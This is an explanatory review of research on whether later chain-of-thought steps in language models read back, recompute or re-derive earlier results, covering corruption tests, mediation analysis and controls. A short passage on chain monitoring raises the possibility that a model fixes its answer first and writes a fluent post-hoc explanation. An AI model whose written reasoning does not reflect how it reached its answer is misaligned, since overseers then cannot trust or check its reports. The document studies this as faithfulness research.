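# Reuse, recomputation and re-derivation of intermediate results in chain-of-thought reasoning

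## Three ways a later step can obtain an earlier result

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a large language model writes out intermediate steps, called the chain, before it gives its final answer. The chain usually contains results that later steps need, such as a subtotal or the value of a variable. At a later step, the model may take such a result from the earlier text, or it may work the result out again. It is hard to tell which it did, because both produce the same text.

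A very small arithmetic problem is enough to show the difficulty. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave language models questions like this one:

"A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?"

Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models the expected format, and they answered with a chain of six equations. The first three lead to B:

"A=1+B, B=2+3, B=5"

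The last three lead to A:

"A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6"

This problem is from the third of five difficulty levels. It takes two additions, and the first equation can't be solved until B is found from the second. The models got nearly all of the problems at this level right. The question contains a 1, a 2 and a 3, but no 5, so where did the 5 in the fifth equation, "A=1+5", come from?

The obvious source is "B=5", two equations earlier. The 5 there is a written value, an intermediate result that appears in the chain as text. If the later step takes the 5 from there, it performs a *read-back* without repeating the addition.

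But the chain also contains "B=2+3", so the model could get the 5 in "A=1+5" by adding B's operands, 2 and 3, again. This *recomputation* relies on the operands in the chain but not on the written value of B, so it would still work if "B=5" were missing.

The question also contains "B=2+3". A step that works out the 5 from the question, without using the chain, performs *prompt re-derivation* (the prompt is the text that the model receives). Here this takes one addition, the same as recomputation, but on longer problems it takes more. For example, at the hardest level, the question is "A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=?", and the chain first establishes that C is 3 and then writes "B=2+3". Recomputing B from the operands in the chain takes one addition, but re-deriving it from the question takes two, because C must be computed first.

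A fourth possibility involves no text at the moment of use. The model may have worked out that B is 5 while processing the question, before writing anything, and stored the result in its activations. A later step could then retrieve this *carried value*, whereas in prompt re-derivation the later step does the addition itself.

These categories depend on what the chain spells out. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer the same kind of two-step problem in a shorter format, "b = 5, a = 6". This chain never restates "2+3", so the operands appear only in the question, and recomputation and prompt re-derivation become the same thing. Read-back remains distinct, and Merin found that the model uses the written b when it computes a, four tokens later. Separating all three routes requires the longer format, where the operands appear twice.

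### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose design explains why a later step can draw on so many sources. A transformer works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or, in the Qwen2.5 models, a single digit. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) describes text generation as a loop. The model processes all the tokens so far, both the question's and its own, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one token, often the one with the highest score. The software appends it to the sequence, and the loop repeats. One pass through the loop therefore produces the 5 in "A=1+5", and the input to that pass is the whole text up to and including "A=1+".

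Within a turn, each token starts out as a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and a stack of layers modifies that vector step by step. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers. The vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state. If $h_{t,\ell}$ is the hidden state of the token at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, then a layer does two additions, as Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, write them (in slightly different notation):

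$$\tilde h_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\ell-1} + \sum_k y_{t,\ell,k}, \qquad h_{t,\ell} = \tilde h_{t,\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\tilde h_{t,\ell})$$

The MLP is a small neural network that works on one position at a time. The terms $y_{t,\ell,k}$ are the outputs of the attention heads, which are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. The 5 therefore reaches the later step through attention, whatever its source.

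An attention head computes three vectors for each position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. (This "value" is a term of art and has nothing to do with the value of B.) To update position $t$, the head compares the query there with the keys of all positions up to $t$, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the value vectors with those weights:

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{s \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad y_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i$$

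Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix. The weight $\alpha_{t,i}$ determines how much position $i$ contributes to the result at position $t$. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when new tokens arrive. The software can therefore store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them each time. The cache saves time but adds no information, because rerunning the model over the same text would produce the same entries, apart from rounding.

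When the model is about to write the 5 in "A=1+5", its cache holds entries for the 2 and the 3 in the question, the 2 and the 3 restated in the chain, and the 5 in "B=5". As long as the whole text fits into the context window, the model can access any of these entries in a single attention step, and the architecture doesn't require it to prefer one of them.

Trained models contain attention heads that look suited to different routes. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) describes a "copy head" in Qwen3-8B. When the phrase "Gary is round" is repeated after appearing in a logic puzzle's solution, each word of the repeat attends to its counterpart in the original, as expected for read-back. In a much smaller transformer, with three layers of two heads each, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found heads that attend strongly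 from the position just before the answer to the last token of the input, which could carry information directly from the question to the answer. Attention maps show only where a head takes its information from, not whether the output would change without it.

Written and carried values also differ in when they become usable. Attention in layer 21 works on hidden states as they stood after layer 20. Suppose the model works out that B is 5 at some earlier position, but only in layer 20 of 28. A later token can then use the result only from layer 21 onwards, which leaves eight layers to work with it. If the model writes the 5 down, the 5 becomes an input token on the next pass, and every layer can use it. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) describes each step in a chain as using a token to preserve an intermediate computation, though the token keeps only a coarse summary of it. The paper treats the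 case where a result already exists but at the wrong depth as a separate problem, and proposes an architecture that writes such results back into shallow cache entries.

Information from the chain can also reach a later step indirectly. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) point out in *Bypassing the Rationale* that a model may read the chain at an early layer and store the information at another position. In the running example, the chain repeats "A=1+B" between "B=5" and "A=1+5", and the hidden state of that B may already hold the 5 by the time the model writes "A=1+5". This would still be read-back, since the value came from the written text, but an experimenter who examined only the position of the written 5 in the later layers could miss it.

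### The question, the chain and the answer as a causal graph

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, put the relation between question, chain and answer into the language of causal mediation analysis, a method for splitting an effect into the part that passes through some intermediate variable and the part that does not. The chain is the intermediate variable, or mediator:

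```
question ---------> chain ---------> answer
    |                                   ^
    |                                   |
    +-----------------------------------+
```

The long arrow at the bottom is the important one. It shows that the question can influence the answer without going through the chain, because the question stays in the model's input while the model writes the answer.

Paul and colleagues attach a quantity to each path. Let $X_0$ be the original question and $R_0$ its chain, and let $X_1$ be an altered question, say one with "B=2+4", with its own chain $R_1$. Write $Y_{ab}$ for the output when the model gets question $X_a$ together with chain $R_b$, scored for correctness. Then

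$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{00} - Y_{10}], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{00} - Y_{01}]$$

The direct effect measures how the model's answer changes when only the question changes, and the indirect effect measures how it changes when only the chain changes. A large indirect effect means that the model relies on the chain.

The graph applies to any later step, so "A=1+5" can replace the answer, with the chain up to that point as the mediator. Prompt re-derivation then follows the bottom arrow. Read-back and recomputation both follow the arrow that leaves the chain, so the graph doesn't distinguish them while the chain is a single object. Separating them requires splitting the chain into "B=2+3" and "B=5", each with its own arrow to the later step.

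Hidden states are a function of the text, so a carried value is attributed to whichever piece of text the model computed it from. If the model worked out the 5 while it processed the question, the influence runs along the bottom arrow, as in prompt re-derivation. The two routes are the same at the level of text, so distinguishing them requires looking inside the model, for example with probes (small classifiers that predict a value from hidden states).

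The bottom arrow is a real possibility even in a problem that calls for written steps. When Merin had Qwen2.5-7B answer random problems of this type directly, with no chain, it got 69% of them right. That is well below its near-perfect score with a chain, but it means the model can often get A from the question alone, and B takes only half of that work. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that a comparison with question-only answers should come before any claim about which parts of a chain matter.

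### Why a correct run fits every route

In the running example, 2+3 equals 5 in both the question and the chain, and the chain contains "B=5". A model would write "A=1+5" whether it read the value back, recomputed it, re-derived it, or carried it along. More correct runs would not show which of these happened, because the sources agree in all of them. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) states the general principle that different causal structures can produce identical observations and still respond differently to an intervention.

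Natural mistakes sometimes make the sources disagree, as when a model wrongly writes "B=6" and continues. But such mistakes are rare in a task this easy, and they are hard to interpret. Whatever caused the wrong value may also affect the later step, so a 6 in "A=1+6" could be a copy of the first mistake or the same mistake made again. Experimenters therefore create the disagreement themselves, either by editing the chain so that its parts conflict or by using activation patching, which replaces hidden states in one run with those from another.

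Even a good intervention must allow for the possibility that several routes may operate at once. The layer equation above adds up the outputs of all heads, so one head can contribute a 5 from "B=5" while another contributes a 5 derived from the question. Dutta and colleagues found something like this in Llama-2 7B. They gave the model puzzles about invented creatures: tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses, Max is a lempus, so is Max bright? The model's chain includes the step "Max is a tumpus", which also follows directly from the question. Several attention heads, all in the 16th layer or later, wrote the answer token at the same time. They took it from the worked examples in the prompt, the question and the chain. How much the model used the chain varied with the kind of step. The proportions may not generalise beyond this one older model and artificial task, but the result shows that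 parallel routes can exist.

Parallel routes complicate experiments because one can compensate when another is blocked. Dutta and colleagues cite earlier work on "backup circuits", components that take over when the primary ones fail, and for this reason they traced the parallel routes without switching any of them off. Suppose someone blocks the path from "B=5" and the model still writes "A=1+5". The model may never have used the written value, or it may have used it in every ordinary run and relied on the operands only when the written value became unavailable. It may then be impossible to attribute the 5 to a single source, since two or three sources each supplied enough to produce it.

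### What depends on the route

People read chains of thought to find out how a model reached its answer, and some safety proposals rely on monitoring them. How much a reader learns depends on whether later steps use the results written in earlier ones. If "A=1+5" takes its 5 from "B=5", then a reader who checks "B=5" is checking something the answer depends on. If the model got the 5 from the question, "B=5" is a by-product that could be wrong without affecting the answer, and the chain doesn't show the computation that produced the answer. Kudo and colleagues raise the extreme possibility that a model settles on its answer while reading the question, then writes a fluent explanation because the format requires one.

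Sathyanarayanan and colleagues stress that a model can score better with a chain even if its answer does not depend on the reasoning in it. Extra tokens may allow extra computation regardless of their content. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Opening the Black Box*, describe experiments in which models solved complex tasks after generating only dots in place of a chain. The survey also connects this problem to models reaching a result in several ways at once, since a single written line of reasoning can describe at most one of them.

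Recomputation falls between reuse and re-derivation. The model still uses the chain, but it computes B again from "B=2+3". The line a reader would naturally check, "B=5", has no influence on what follows, so the line to check is "B=2+3".

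## Editing the written chain and watching the answer

An experimenter can make the sources disagree by rewriting part of the chain and letting the model continue from there. A *corruption test* does this and records whether the answer changes. It needs no access to the model's internals, and researchers have run such tests on models ranging from a small fine-tuned one to GPT-4. What a result means depends on which part of the chain the experimenter edited, which varies a lot between published experiments.

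### What each route predicts

In the running example, the question is "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". The chain starts with "A=1+B, B=2+3, B=5" and ends with "A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6". Suppose an experimenter edits one or both of the chain's equations for B, cuts the chain off after "A=1+", and lets the model write the next digit. The table below is an illustration, with entries derived from the definitions of the routes rather than measured. The question contains "B=2+3" in every row.

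| Edit | Equations for B in the chain | Digit under read-back | Digit under recomputation | Digit under prompt re-derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B=2+3, B=5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Value edit | B=2+3, B=8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Consistent edit | B=2+4, B=6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Three-way edit | B=2+4, B=8 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The value edit changes only the written value. An answer of 8 can only come from read-back, but a 5 could come from the operands in the chain or from those in the question. The consistent edit changes the operands and the value together, so the chain is correct arithmetic for a slightly different problem. A 5 must then come from the question, while a 6 may be a copy of the written value or a fresh sum of 2 and 4. The three-way edit makes each route produce a different digit, but the chain then contradicts both the question and itself.

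The table has no separate column for carried values. A carried value computed from the question gives 5 after every edit, as prompt re-derivation does, and one computed from the operands in the chain falls under recomputation.

### From digits to shares

Now suppose someone runs these edits on many problems of the same kind. Let $r$, $c$ and $p$ be the shares of problems in which the digit comes from read-back, recomputation and prompt re-derivation, with $r+c+p=1$. Ignoring plain arithmetic errors, the value edit gives

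$$P(8)=r, \qquad P(5)=c+p$$

and the consistent edit gives

$$P(6)=r+c, \qquad P(5)=p.$$

The two edits group the routes differently, so together they determine all three shares. If the model writes 8 in 70% of the value edits and 6 in 90% of the consistent edits, then $r$ is 0.7, $p$ is 0.1, and $c$ is the difference between the two rates, 0.2. The three-way edit should then produce 8, 6 and 5 in 70%, 20% and 10% of cases.

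All this assumes that an edit leaves the shares as they were. That fails if the model notices the error and only then works the value out again. ("Notices" here means no more than that the contradiction changes which route the model uses.) Let $d_{\text{val}}$ be the chance that a value edit has this effect on a model that would otherwise have followed the chain to a wrong digit, let $d_{\text{con}}$ be the same chance for a consistent edit, and suppose the model always writes 5 afterwards. The observed rates become

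$$P(8)=r(1-d_{\text{val}}), \qquad P(6)=(r+c)(1-d_{\text{con}}),$$

and their difference, which was supposed to be $c$, is now

$$c(1-d_{\text{con}})+r(d_{\text{val}}-d_{\text{con}}).$$

$d_{\text{val}}$ is probably the larger of the two, because the error in "B=2+3, B=8" is visible without the question, whereas the error in "B=2+4, B=6" can be detected only by comparing it with the question. Suppose a model always reads back in ordinary runs, so that $r=1$, and detects half of the value edits and a tenth of the consistent ones. It writes 8 in 50% of cases and 6 in 90%, so the simple subtraction gives recomputation a 40% share when the true share is zero. Running the three-way edit as well would probably expose the problem, since its rates would be unlikely to match, but it would not reveal the true shares.

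The shares can also mislead when the model does not detect the edit. They assume each digit comes from a single route, but attention heads can add up contributions from several places. Suppose the written value, the chain's operands and the question's operands have equal weight. After the value edit, 5 has twice the weight of 8, so the model answers 5, which suggests $r=0$. After the consistent edit, 6 has twice the weight of 5, so the model answers 6, which suggests $r+c=1$. The algebra then attributes everything to recomputation, even though all three sources count equally.

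### Why corruption cannot exclude re-derivation

Better estimates would not fully solve these problems. One model might read B from the chain in every ordinary run but return to the question whenever the chain contradicts the question. Another might never use the chain and derive B from the question every time. Both would write 5 after all three edits, so a corruption test can't distinguish them, even though the first model depends on the written value in every ordinary run.

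A correct answer after corruption therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the chain, or identify where else the value came from. After a value edit, the model could have recomputed the value from the operands in the chain, in which case it was still reasoning from its own text.

A changed answer has the opposite weakness, because it can hide the question's contribution to ordinary answers. Suppose the written value adds three points to the score of its digit and the question adds two points to the digit it implies. In an ordinary run, both support 5, which gets five points. If the experimenter changes the written 5 to 8, then 8 gets three points and 5 gets two, so the model answers 8 every time. The experimenter estimates $r=1$ and $p=0$, although the question contributed to every ordinary answer. The written value outweighs the question when they conflict, but the model may still re-derive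 the answer when they agree.

Any edit that makes the sources give different values creates a conflict in the text, and the output then shows how the model resolves that conflict. Deleting "B=5" instead of altering it avoids the conflict, but a correct digit then shows only that the remaining text was enough to produce it.

Corruption tests are still informative. A model that copies nearly every altered value probably relies on unaltered ones too, since it would be odd for a network to use the written value only when it is wrong. But other evidence is needed to show that the model does not work from the question, because these tests show only that the chain can override it.

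### Truncation, mistakes and filler

Most later work starts from the experiments that Lanham, Chen and colleagues reported in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model questions from eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 chains for each question. The chains averaged four sentences. After each chain, they asked the model in a separate turn for the single most likely answer.

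In one experiment, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it did after the whole chain. In another, a second model wrote a mistaken version of one sentence, the tested model generated the rest of the chain, and they then asked it for the answer in a separate turn. They summarised both experiments with an area-over-the-curve score, which is 0 if the answer never changes and rises as changes become more frequent.

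The scores varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, they were 0.44 for truncation and 0.52 for added mistakes. On ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, they were 0.02 and 0.07. Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, in which the model writes the chain after settling on a conclusion. That fits ARC Easy, where the model got 96% of the questions right with no chain at all. But an answer can also stay the same after truncation because the remaining sentences are sufficient. If the running example is cut off after "B=2+3", the model can still add 2 and 3.

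The mistakes were free-form, which makes them hard to place in the table of edits. In the published example, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The mistaken sentence replaces the 24% with 20%. The model then calculates that 20% of 30% is 6%, which is not among the options, and picks 4.67%. This mistake changes an operand before the chain has stated any result, and the model clearly used the chain's 20% instead of the question's 24%. Other mistakes may change a result or a line of argument. The pooled score mixes edits for which the routes make different predictions, so it can't be used to estimate $r$, $c$ or $p$.

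The third experiment replaced the whole chain with filler, a row of dots up to the length of the longest chain sampled for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any task. Filler removes the chain's written values and operands but keeps the extra token positions, so for this model the benefit of a chain came from its content. The result doesn't show which part of the content mattered, or whether the model also worked from the question when it had a real chain.

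Lanham and colleagues presented each test as ruling out one way for a chain to be unfaithful, and wrote that they had no independent access to the model's internal process. They also found that on seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, which suggests that a more capable model can work out more from the question alone.

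### Checking for the value the edit predicts

An editing experiment is more informative if researchers specify in advance what the model should write when it follows the edit. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, did this for two tasks with a fixed procedure. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B on worked solutions, replaced one number in a solution the model had generated, deleted everything after it, and let the model finish. They counted an edit as successful if the output matched a simulation of the procedure with the altered number.

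One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers digit by digit. While multiplying 8493 by 7, the model wrote that 3×7 is 21, then wrote the digit 1 and the carry 2. Zhu and colleagues changed the carry to 4. This was a pure value edit, since the 21 that implies a carry of 2 stayed in the text. The model used the edited carry and gave 59471 instead of 59451.

The most common failures were what the researchers call shortcut errors, which mostly occur when a factor is 0 or 1. In the calculation of 7967×1000, they changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as it should, but the partial product stated a few tokens later stayed the same. Multiplying by 1 needs no digit-by-digit work, and the model had apparently copied 7967 directly. Because 7967 appears in both the question and the chain, it is unclear which one the model copied.

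The other task was to find the path through a grid of numbers, moving only right and down, that has the largest sum. The chain is a second grid, in which each entry is the best total up to that cell:

$$S_{i,j}=\max(S_{i-1,j},\,S_{i,j-1})+W_{i,j}$$

Here $W$ is the grid in the question. The chain doesn't repeat the grid, so recomputation and prompt re-derivation are the same, as they are in Merin's shorter format. Edits succeeded considerably more often on this task than on multiplication. That makes sense, because a model can bypass a written total only by redoing the sums and comparisons that led to it.

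The grid task also shows why the final answer can fail to indicate whether a model used an edited value. One of the printed examples has the numbers 15, 5, 59, 62 and 22 in its top row, so the chain starts with 15, 20, 79, 141 and 163. Suppose someone changes the 20 to 29. A model that uses the edited value writes 88 next, while one that recomputes from the grid writes 79. The best path runs down the left-hand side and does not include that cell, so the answer is 498 in both cases, and a model that ignored the edit would still match the simulation's final answer.

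It is uncertain how far the findings apply to other models and tasks. The model was trained on up to 90,000 solutions for each problem size, and in all of them the next value followed correctly from the previous ones, which teaches it to rely on what is written. Zhu and colleagues list the two synthetic tasks and the single small model as limitations.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the model's confidence instead of its output. They took the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the correct answer's first token, subtracted the highest logit among all other tokens, and divided by a constant for each model. With this lead written as $LD$, their measure is

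$$\text{NLDD}=\frac{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|}\times 100.$$

When the correct answer leads after the clean chain, a score of 0 means the corruption had no effect, 100 means the lead disappeared, and a negative score means it grew. Value edits for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, included changing "15×2 = 30" to "15×2 = 32". Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.7, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B 96.1 and Gemma-2-9B 61.5.

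These scores can't be read as very high values of $r$, because Ye and colleagues deleted all the steps after the corrupted one. The model therefore lost the rest of the solution as well as the correct value, and either loss would lower its confidence. They note that, conversely, a low score may mean only that the earlier steps were enough. The measure also compares the correct answer with the highest-scoring alternative, which may not be the answer that follows from 32.

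On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, the same measure gave 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder, 20.6 for Llama and −52.5 for Gemma, though all three solved at least 99% of the puzzles. A typical edit changed "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma's negative score as a sign that the chain distracts the model from an answer it has already computed. The score could equally mean that a blatant contradiction makes Gemma rely more on the question than it normally does.

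### Models that recover from an edit

Large models often reach the right answer despite a corrupted chain. Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, changed a randomly chosen number in each of GPT-4's correct GSM8K chains by up to 3 and had the model write the rest again. The error did not reach the answer in 68% of cases, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5.

If these had all been value edits, the 68% would fit equally well a model with $r=0.32$ that never notices an edit and a model with $r=1$ that notices 68% of them. Gao left the mechanism open and named typo correction as one candidate. He also raised the voting problem, in which a model takes the most common value among several places in its context, so editing any one of them changes little even though information flows from all of them.

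Gao also looked at the problems that GPT-4 could solve only with a chain. Even on these, 65% of the answers were right after the edit. A model that can't solve a whole problem in one step can evidently still correct one number, particularly when it can use the rest of the chain to do it.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested whether seven models could recover from an error inserted into a partial solution. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B inserted the error, and the model continued as though it had written all of the text. The table gives the success rates of five of the models on GSM8K. For the last column, Llama 3.1 405B wrote the opening as well as the error.

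| Model | No edit | Edited opening, model's own | Edited opening, by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

QwQ's recovery rates count against the idea of fixed shares. It recovered from two thirds of the errors in its own openings but only a quarter of those in openings it had not written. Silver and colleagues found that it adopted its usual self-checking style only when the opening's style suited it. How often a model overrides the chain can therefore depend on the wording around the error.

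Their transcripts also show where some of the corrections came from. In one problem, a carton of ice cream holds 15 servings, but the edited opening changes this to 20. Mistral's Nemo 12B continued by dividing 60 servings by 15, without comment. The opening contains no 15, so it must have come from the question. The source is less clear in another case, where the edited opening reads "125 pounds - 498 pounds" and Gemma 2 27B completed it with "= 623 pounds", which is the sum. The instruction to add could have come from the question or from a heading in the opening about the combined weight.

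In a third transcript, a dog groomer offers a 30% discount on a $100 job, but the edited opening gives the discount as 50%. Qwen 2.5 72B used the edited figure and got $50. It then wrote that the problem gives 30%, redid the calculation and answered $70. This counts as a recovery in the experiment because the score is based on the final answer, even though the steps immediately after the edit used the wrong figure.

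### Does forced continuation keep the question out?

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a much larger study of the same kind. They took chains in which Gemma-2-9B-IT had reached the right answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. This produced 21,238 continuations on GSM8K, MMLU exam questions and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the continuations into silent bypass (the model carries on correctly as if the edit weren't there), self-correction (it points out the error and recovers) and error propagation (it follows the edit to a wrong answer).

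| Task | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu argue that forced continuation avoids a flaw in the simpler design, in which the experimenter shows the model the corrupted chain and asks for the answer in a separate turn. They say the separate turn lets the model derive the answer again from the question.

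The question stays in the model's input when the model continues an edited chain, so the model can still use it to work out the answer. One of the paper's own illustrations shows this. The original step reads "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8", and the edited version consistently changes the number bought to 7 and the total to 12. In the self-correcting continuation, the model writes that "the problem says she buys 3, not 7", which requires access to the problem. In the bypassing continuation, it simply gives the total as 8. Nothing in the edited step yields 8, so the value must come from the question or from something the model wrote earlier. For an edit like this, silent bypass may well be re-derivation from the prompt.

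Forced continuation removes the explicit request for an answer, and such a request might prompt the model to start afresh. But it also makes re-derivation easier, because a model that continues its chain can use any number of tokens for reworking, while a model that must answer at once has only a single pass. To keep the model from working from the question again, an experimenter would have to remove the question from the context or block the model's access to it.

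The 94.5% for GSM8K is also surprising because Gemma 2 27B, a larger model from the same family, recovered only 12% of the time on the same dataset in Silver and colleagues' experiment. Differences between the edits probably explain much of the gap. Silver and colleagues told their editing model to make a change that would lead to a wrong answer if followed. Nearly four fifths of Jia and Mu's GSM8K edits swapped an operator, for example a plus for a minus. If such a swap leaves the original result unchanged, a model that reads the result back gets the right answer, and Jia and Mu count it as having bypassed its chain.

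The distinction between bypass and self-correction is also unreliable. A language model assigned those labels, and when Jia and Mu varied its instructions, the share of bypass among continuations without error propagation ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators agreed almost perfectly, but they classified most of the "self-corrections" they checked as bypass. The labels therefore can't be used to estimate how often the model detects an edit, and a model could also correct an error without writing anything about it. The distinction between error propagation and everything else is much more reliable. The annotators agreed on it in all 500 cases and matched the study's labels in 96%.

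That firmer measure supports the study's main finding, that models follow a corrupted chain more often on tasks they find hard. Numerical errors propagated in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and in 64.5% on BBH's multistep arithmetic, though verbal edits to the same BBH problems propagated in only 18.6%. A low rate on easy problems could mean that the model was working from the question all along, or equally that it finds errors in those problems quickly and fixes them.

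Jia and Mu repeated the multistep arithmetic edits with errors of different sizes, which helps a little in choosing between these explanations. The error propagated in 68.1% of cases when they added 1 to a number, 66.4% when they doubled it, and 64.5% when they doubled it and added 3. If propagation depended mainly on whether the model noticed the error, the rates should have fallen more steeply, because larger errors should be easier to catch. However, a model that reacts to any mismatch, whatever its size, would also produce similar rates.

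## Controls for the question and for the stated answer

In a corruption test, the model has two easy ways to get the answer right. It can work from the question, which is still in its input, or copy the answer, which many chains state at the end. Experimenters can control for the question by measuring the model's accuracy without a chain, or by hiding the question once the model has written a chain. They can control for the stated answer by deleting it or replacing it with a wrong one.

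### Accuracy without a chain

When a model can answer a question without any chain, its answer will often survive damage to the chain. Garcia calls this the question-solvability confound. Let $D$ be a set of problems, each with a question and a chain. Let $\mathrm{acc}(f,D)$ be the share that model $f$ gets right when it receives both, and $\mathrm{acc}_\emptyset(D)$ its *question-only accuracy*, the share it gets right from the question with no chain. The confound is present when

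$$\mathrm{acc}(f,D)-\mathrm{acc}_\emptyset(D)\le\epsilon$$

for some small threshold $\epsilon$. Garcia therefore requires two tests, in this order, before anyone claims that the steps at a set of positions $P$ matter. The chain must first improve accuracy by some minimum amount, with a statistical test that rejects equality:

$$\mathrm{acc}(f,D)-\mathrm{acc}_\emptyset(D)>\epsilon_{\min}$$

Only then does a drop in accuracy count as evidence. If $c^P$ is the chain with the steps at $P$ corrupted, the second condition is

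$$\mathrm{acc}(f,D)-\mathrm{acc}(f(\cdot,c^P),D)>0,$$

which a paired test on the same problems must confirm.

Garcia applied the two-test rule to 60 synthetic problems he made, whose chains pick out the relevant quantities in the first third and never restate the answer at the end. Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) solved 48 of them with the chain and 14 without it. The gap is 0.800 − 0.233 = 0.567, so the first condition holds. With the first third of each chain corrupted, the model solved only 2. The drop is 0.800 − 0.033 = 0.767, so the second condition also holds, and Garcia concludes that the first third matters. Qwen 2.5-3B solved 11 of the same problems with the chain and 5 without it, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). With the first third corrupted, it failed 10 of those 11. That drop is statistically significant, but it supports no conclusion under the rule because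 the first condition was not met.

The rule is stricter than some purposes require. Phi-3-mini solved 14 problems from the question alone but only 2 when it also had a corrupted chain, so the chain made it fail at least 12 problems it could otherwise solve. This is direct evidence that the chain can override the question, and it doesn't depend on the first test.

If a model fails the first test by being equally accurate with and without a chain, that shows only that it could answer primarily from the question. Garcia writes that it does, but a model that can add 2 and 3 unaided may still copy the 5 whenever the chain contains one.

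Low question-only accuracy limits how often the model could have worked out the whole answer from the question in the single pass that the test allows. On 100 GSM8K problems, Qwen 2.5-3B got 97% right with the chain and 6% without it, so it could have done this on at most about 6% of them.

However, the limit applies to the whole answer, not to each step. Suppose a model can do one addition in a single pass almost every time but can never do two, and it is given the question "A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=?". Its question-only accuracy on A is no better than guessing, so the problem passes the first test with the largest possible gap. But C takes only one addition, and both operands are in the question, so when the model later writes "B=2+3", it may well have computed the 3 from the question again. It can then get the value of B by combining "C=3" from the chain with "B=2+C" from the question. The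 question could thus contribute to every step, even though the model can't answer it directly.

A better-matched control would ask for the intermediate value, ending the question with "B=?" instead of "A=?". Nearly any current model would answer correctly for a sum like 2+3, so the control could not rule out re-derivation there. It could do so only for values that take many steps to compute.

A model's accuracy when it must answer immediately also depends on how much of the chain it has been given. In another of Garcia's experiments, a model received the question and the first few steps of a correct GSM8K chain, and had to answer at once. It got 2% right with no steps, 27% with two, 53% with three and 77% with four. If an experimenter corrupts the fifth step of a chain, the relevant comparison is therefore the accuracy with the question and four intact steps, which is far higher than the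 accuracy with the question alone.

### When the chain states the answer

The GSM8K chains in Garcia's experiments end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". His corruption procedure swaps operators and adds 1 to numbers, so corrupting the last third of a chain makes both the stated answer and the reasoning just before it wrong. This lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. Taken alone, these results suggest that the model depends on its last steps and ignores the others.

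Garcia then removed the answer sentence and kept the reasoning. Accuracy was 96% with an intact chain and 92% with the last third corrupted, so the effect of corruption shrank from 76 percentage points to 4. He presents this as a comparison of 300 matched problems, although his results list the 76-point effect for a sample of 100. The p-value he reports, 0.022, is for the remaining 4-point drop, in which 18 problems went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. It doesn't test the reduction in the effect, though the reduction is large enough to be convincing without a test.

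So most of the original effect came from the model copying a stated answer. This is read-back of the last value in the chain, and it gives little evidence about whether the model reads back earlier values. Suppose the running example ended with "A=1+5, A=6. The answer is 6", and someone changed the last 6 to a 7. If the model then answers 7, it has copied the answer sentence, but we still don't know whether it took the 5 in "A=1+5" from "B=5".

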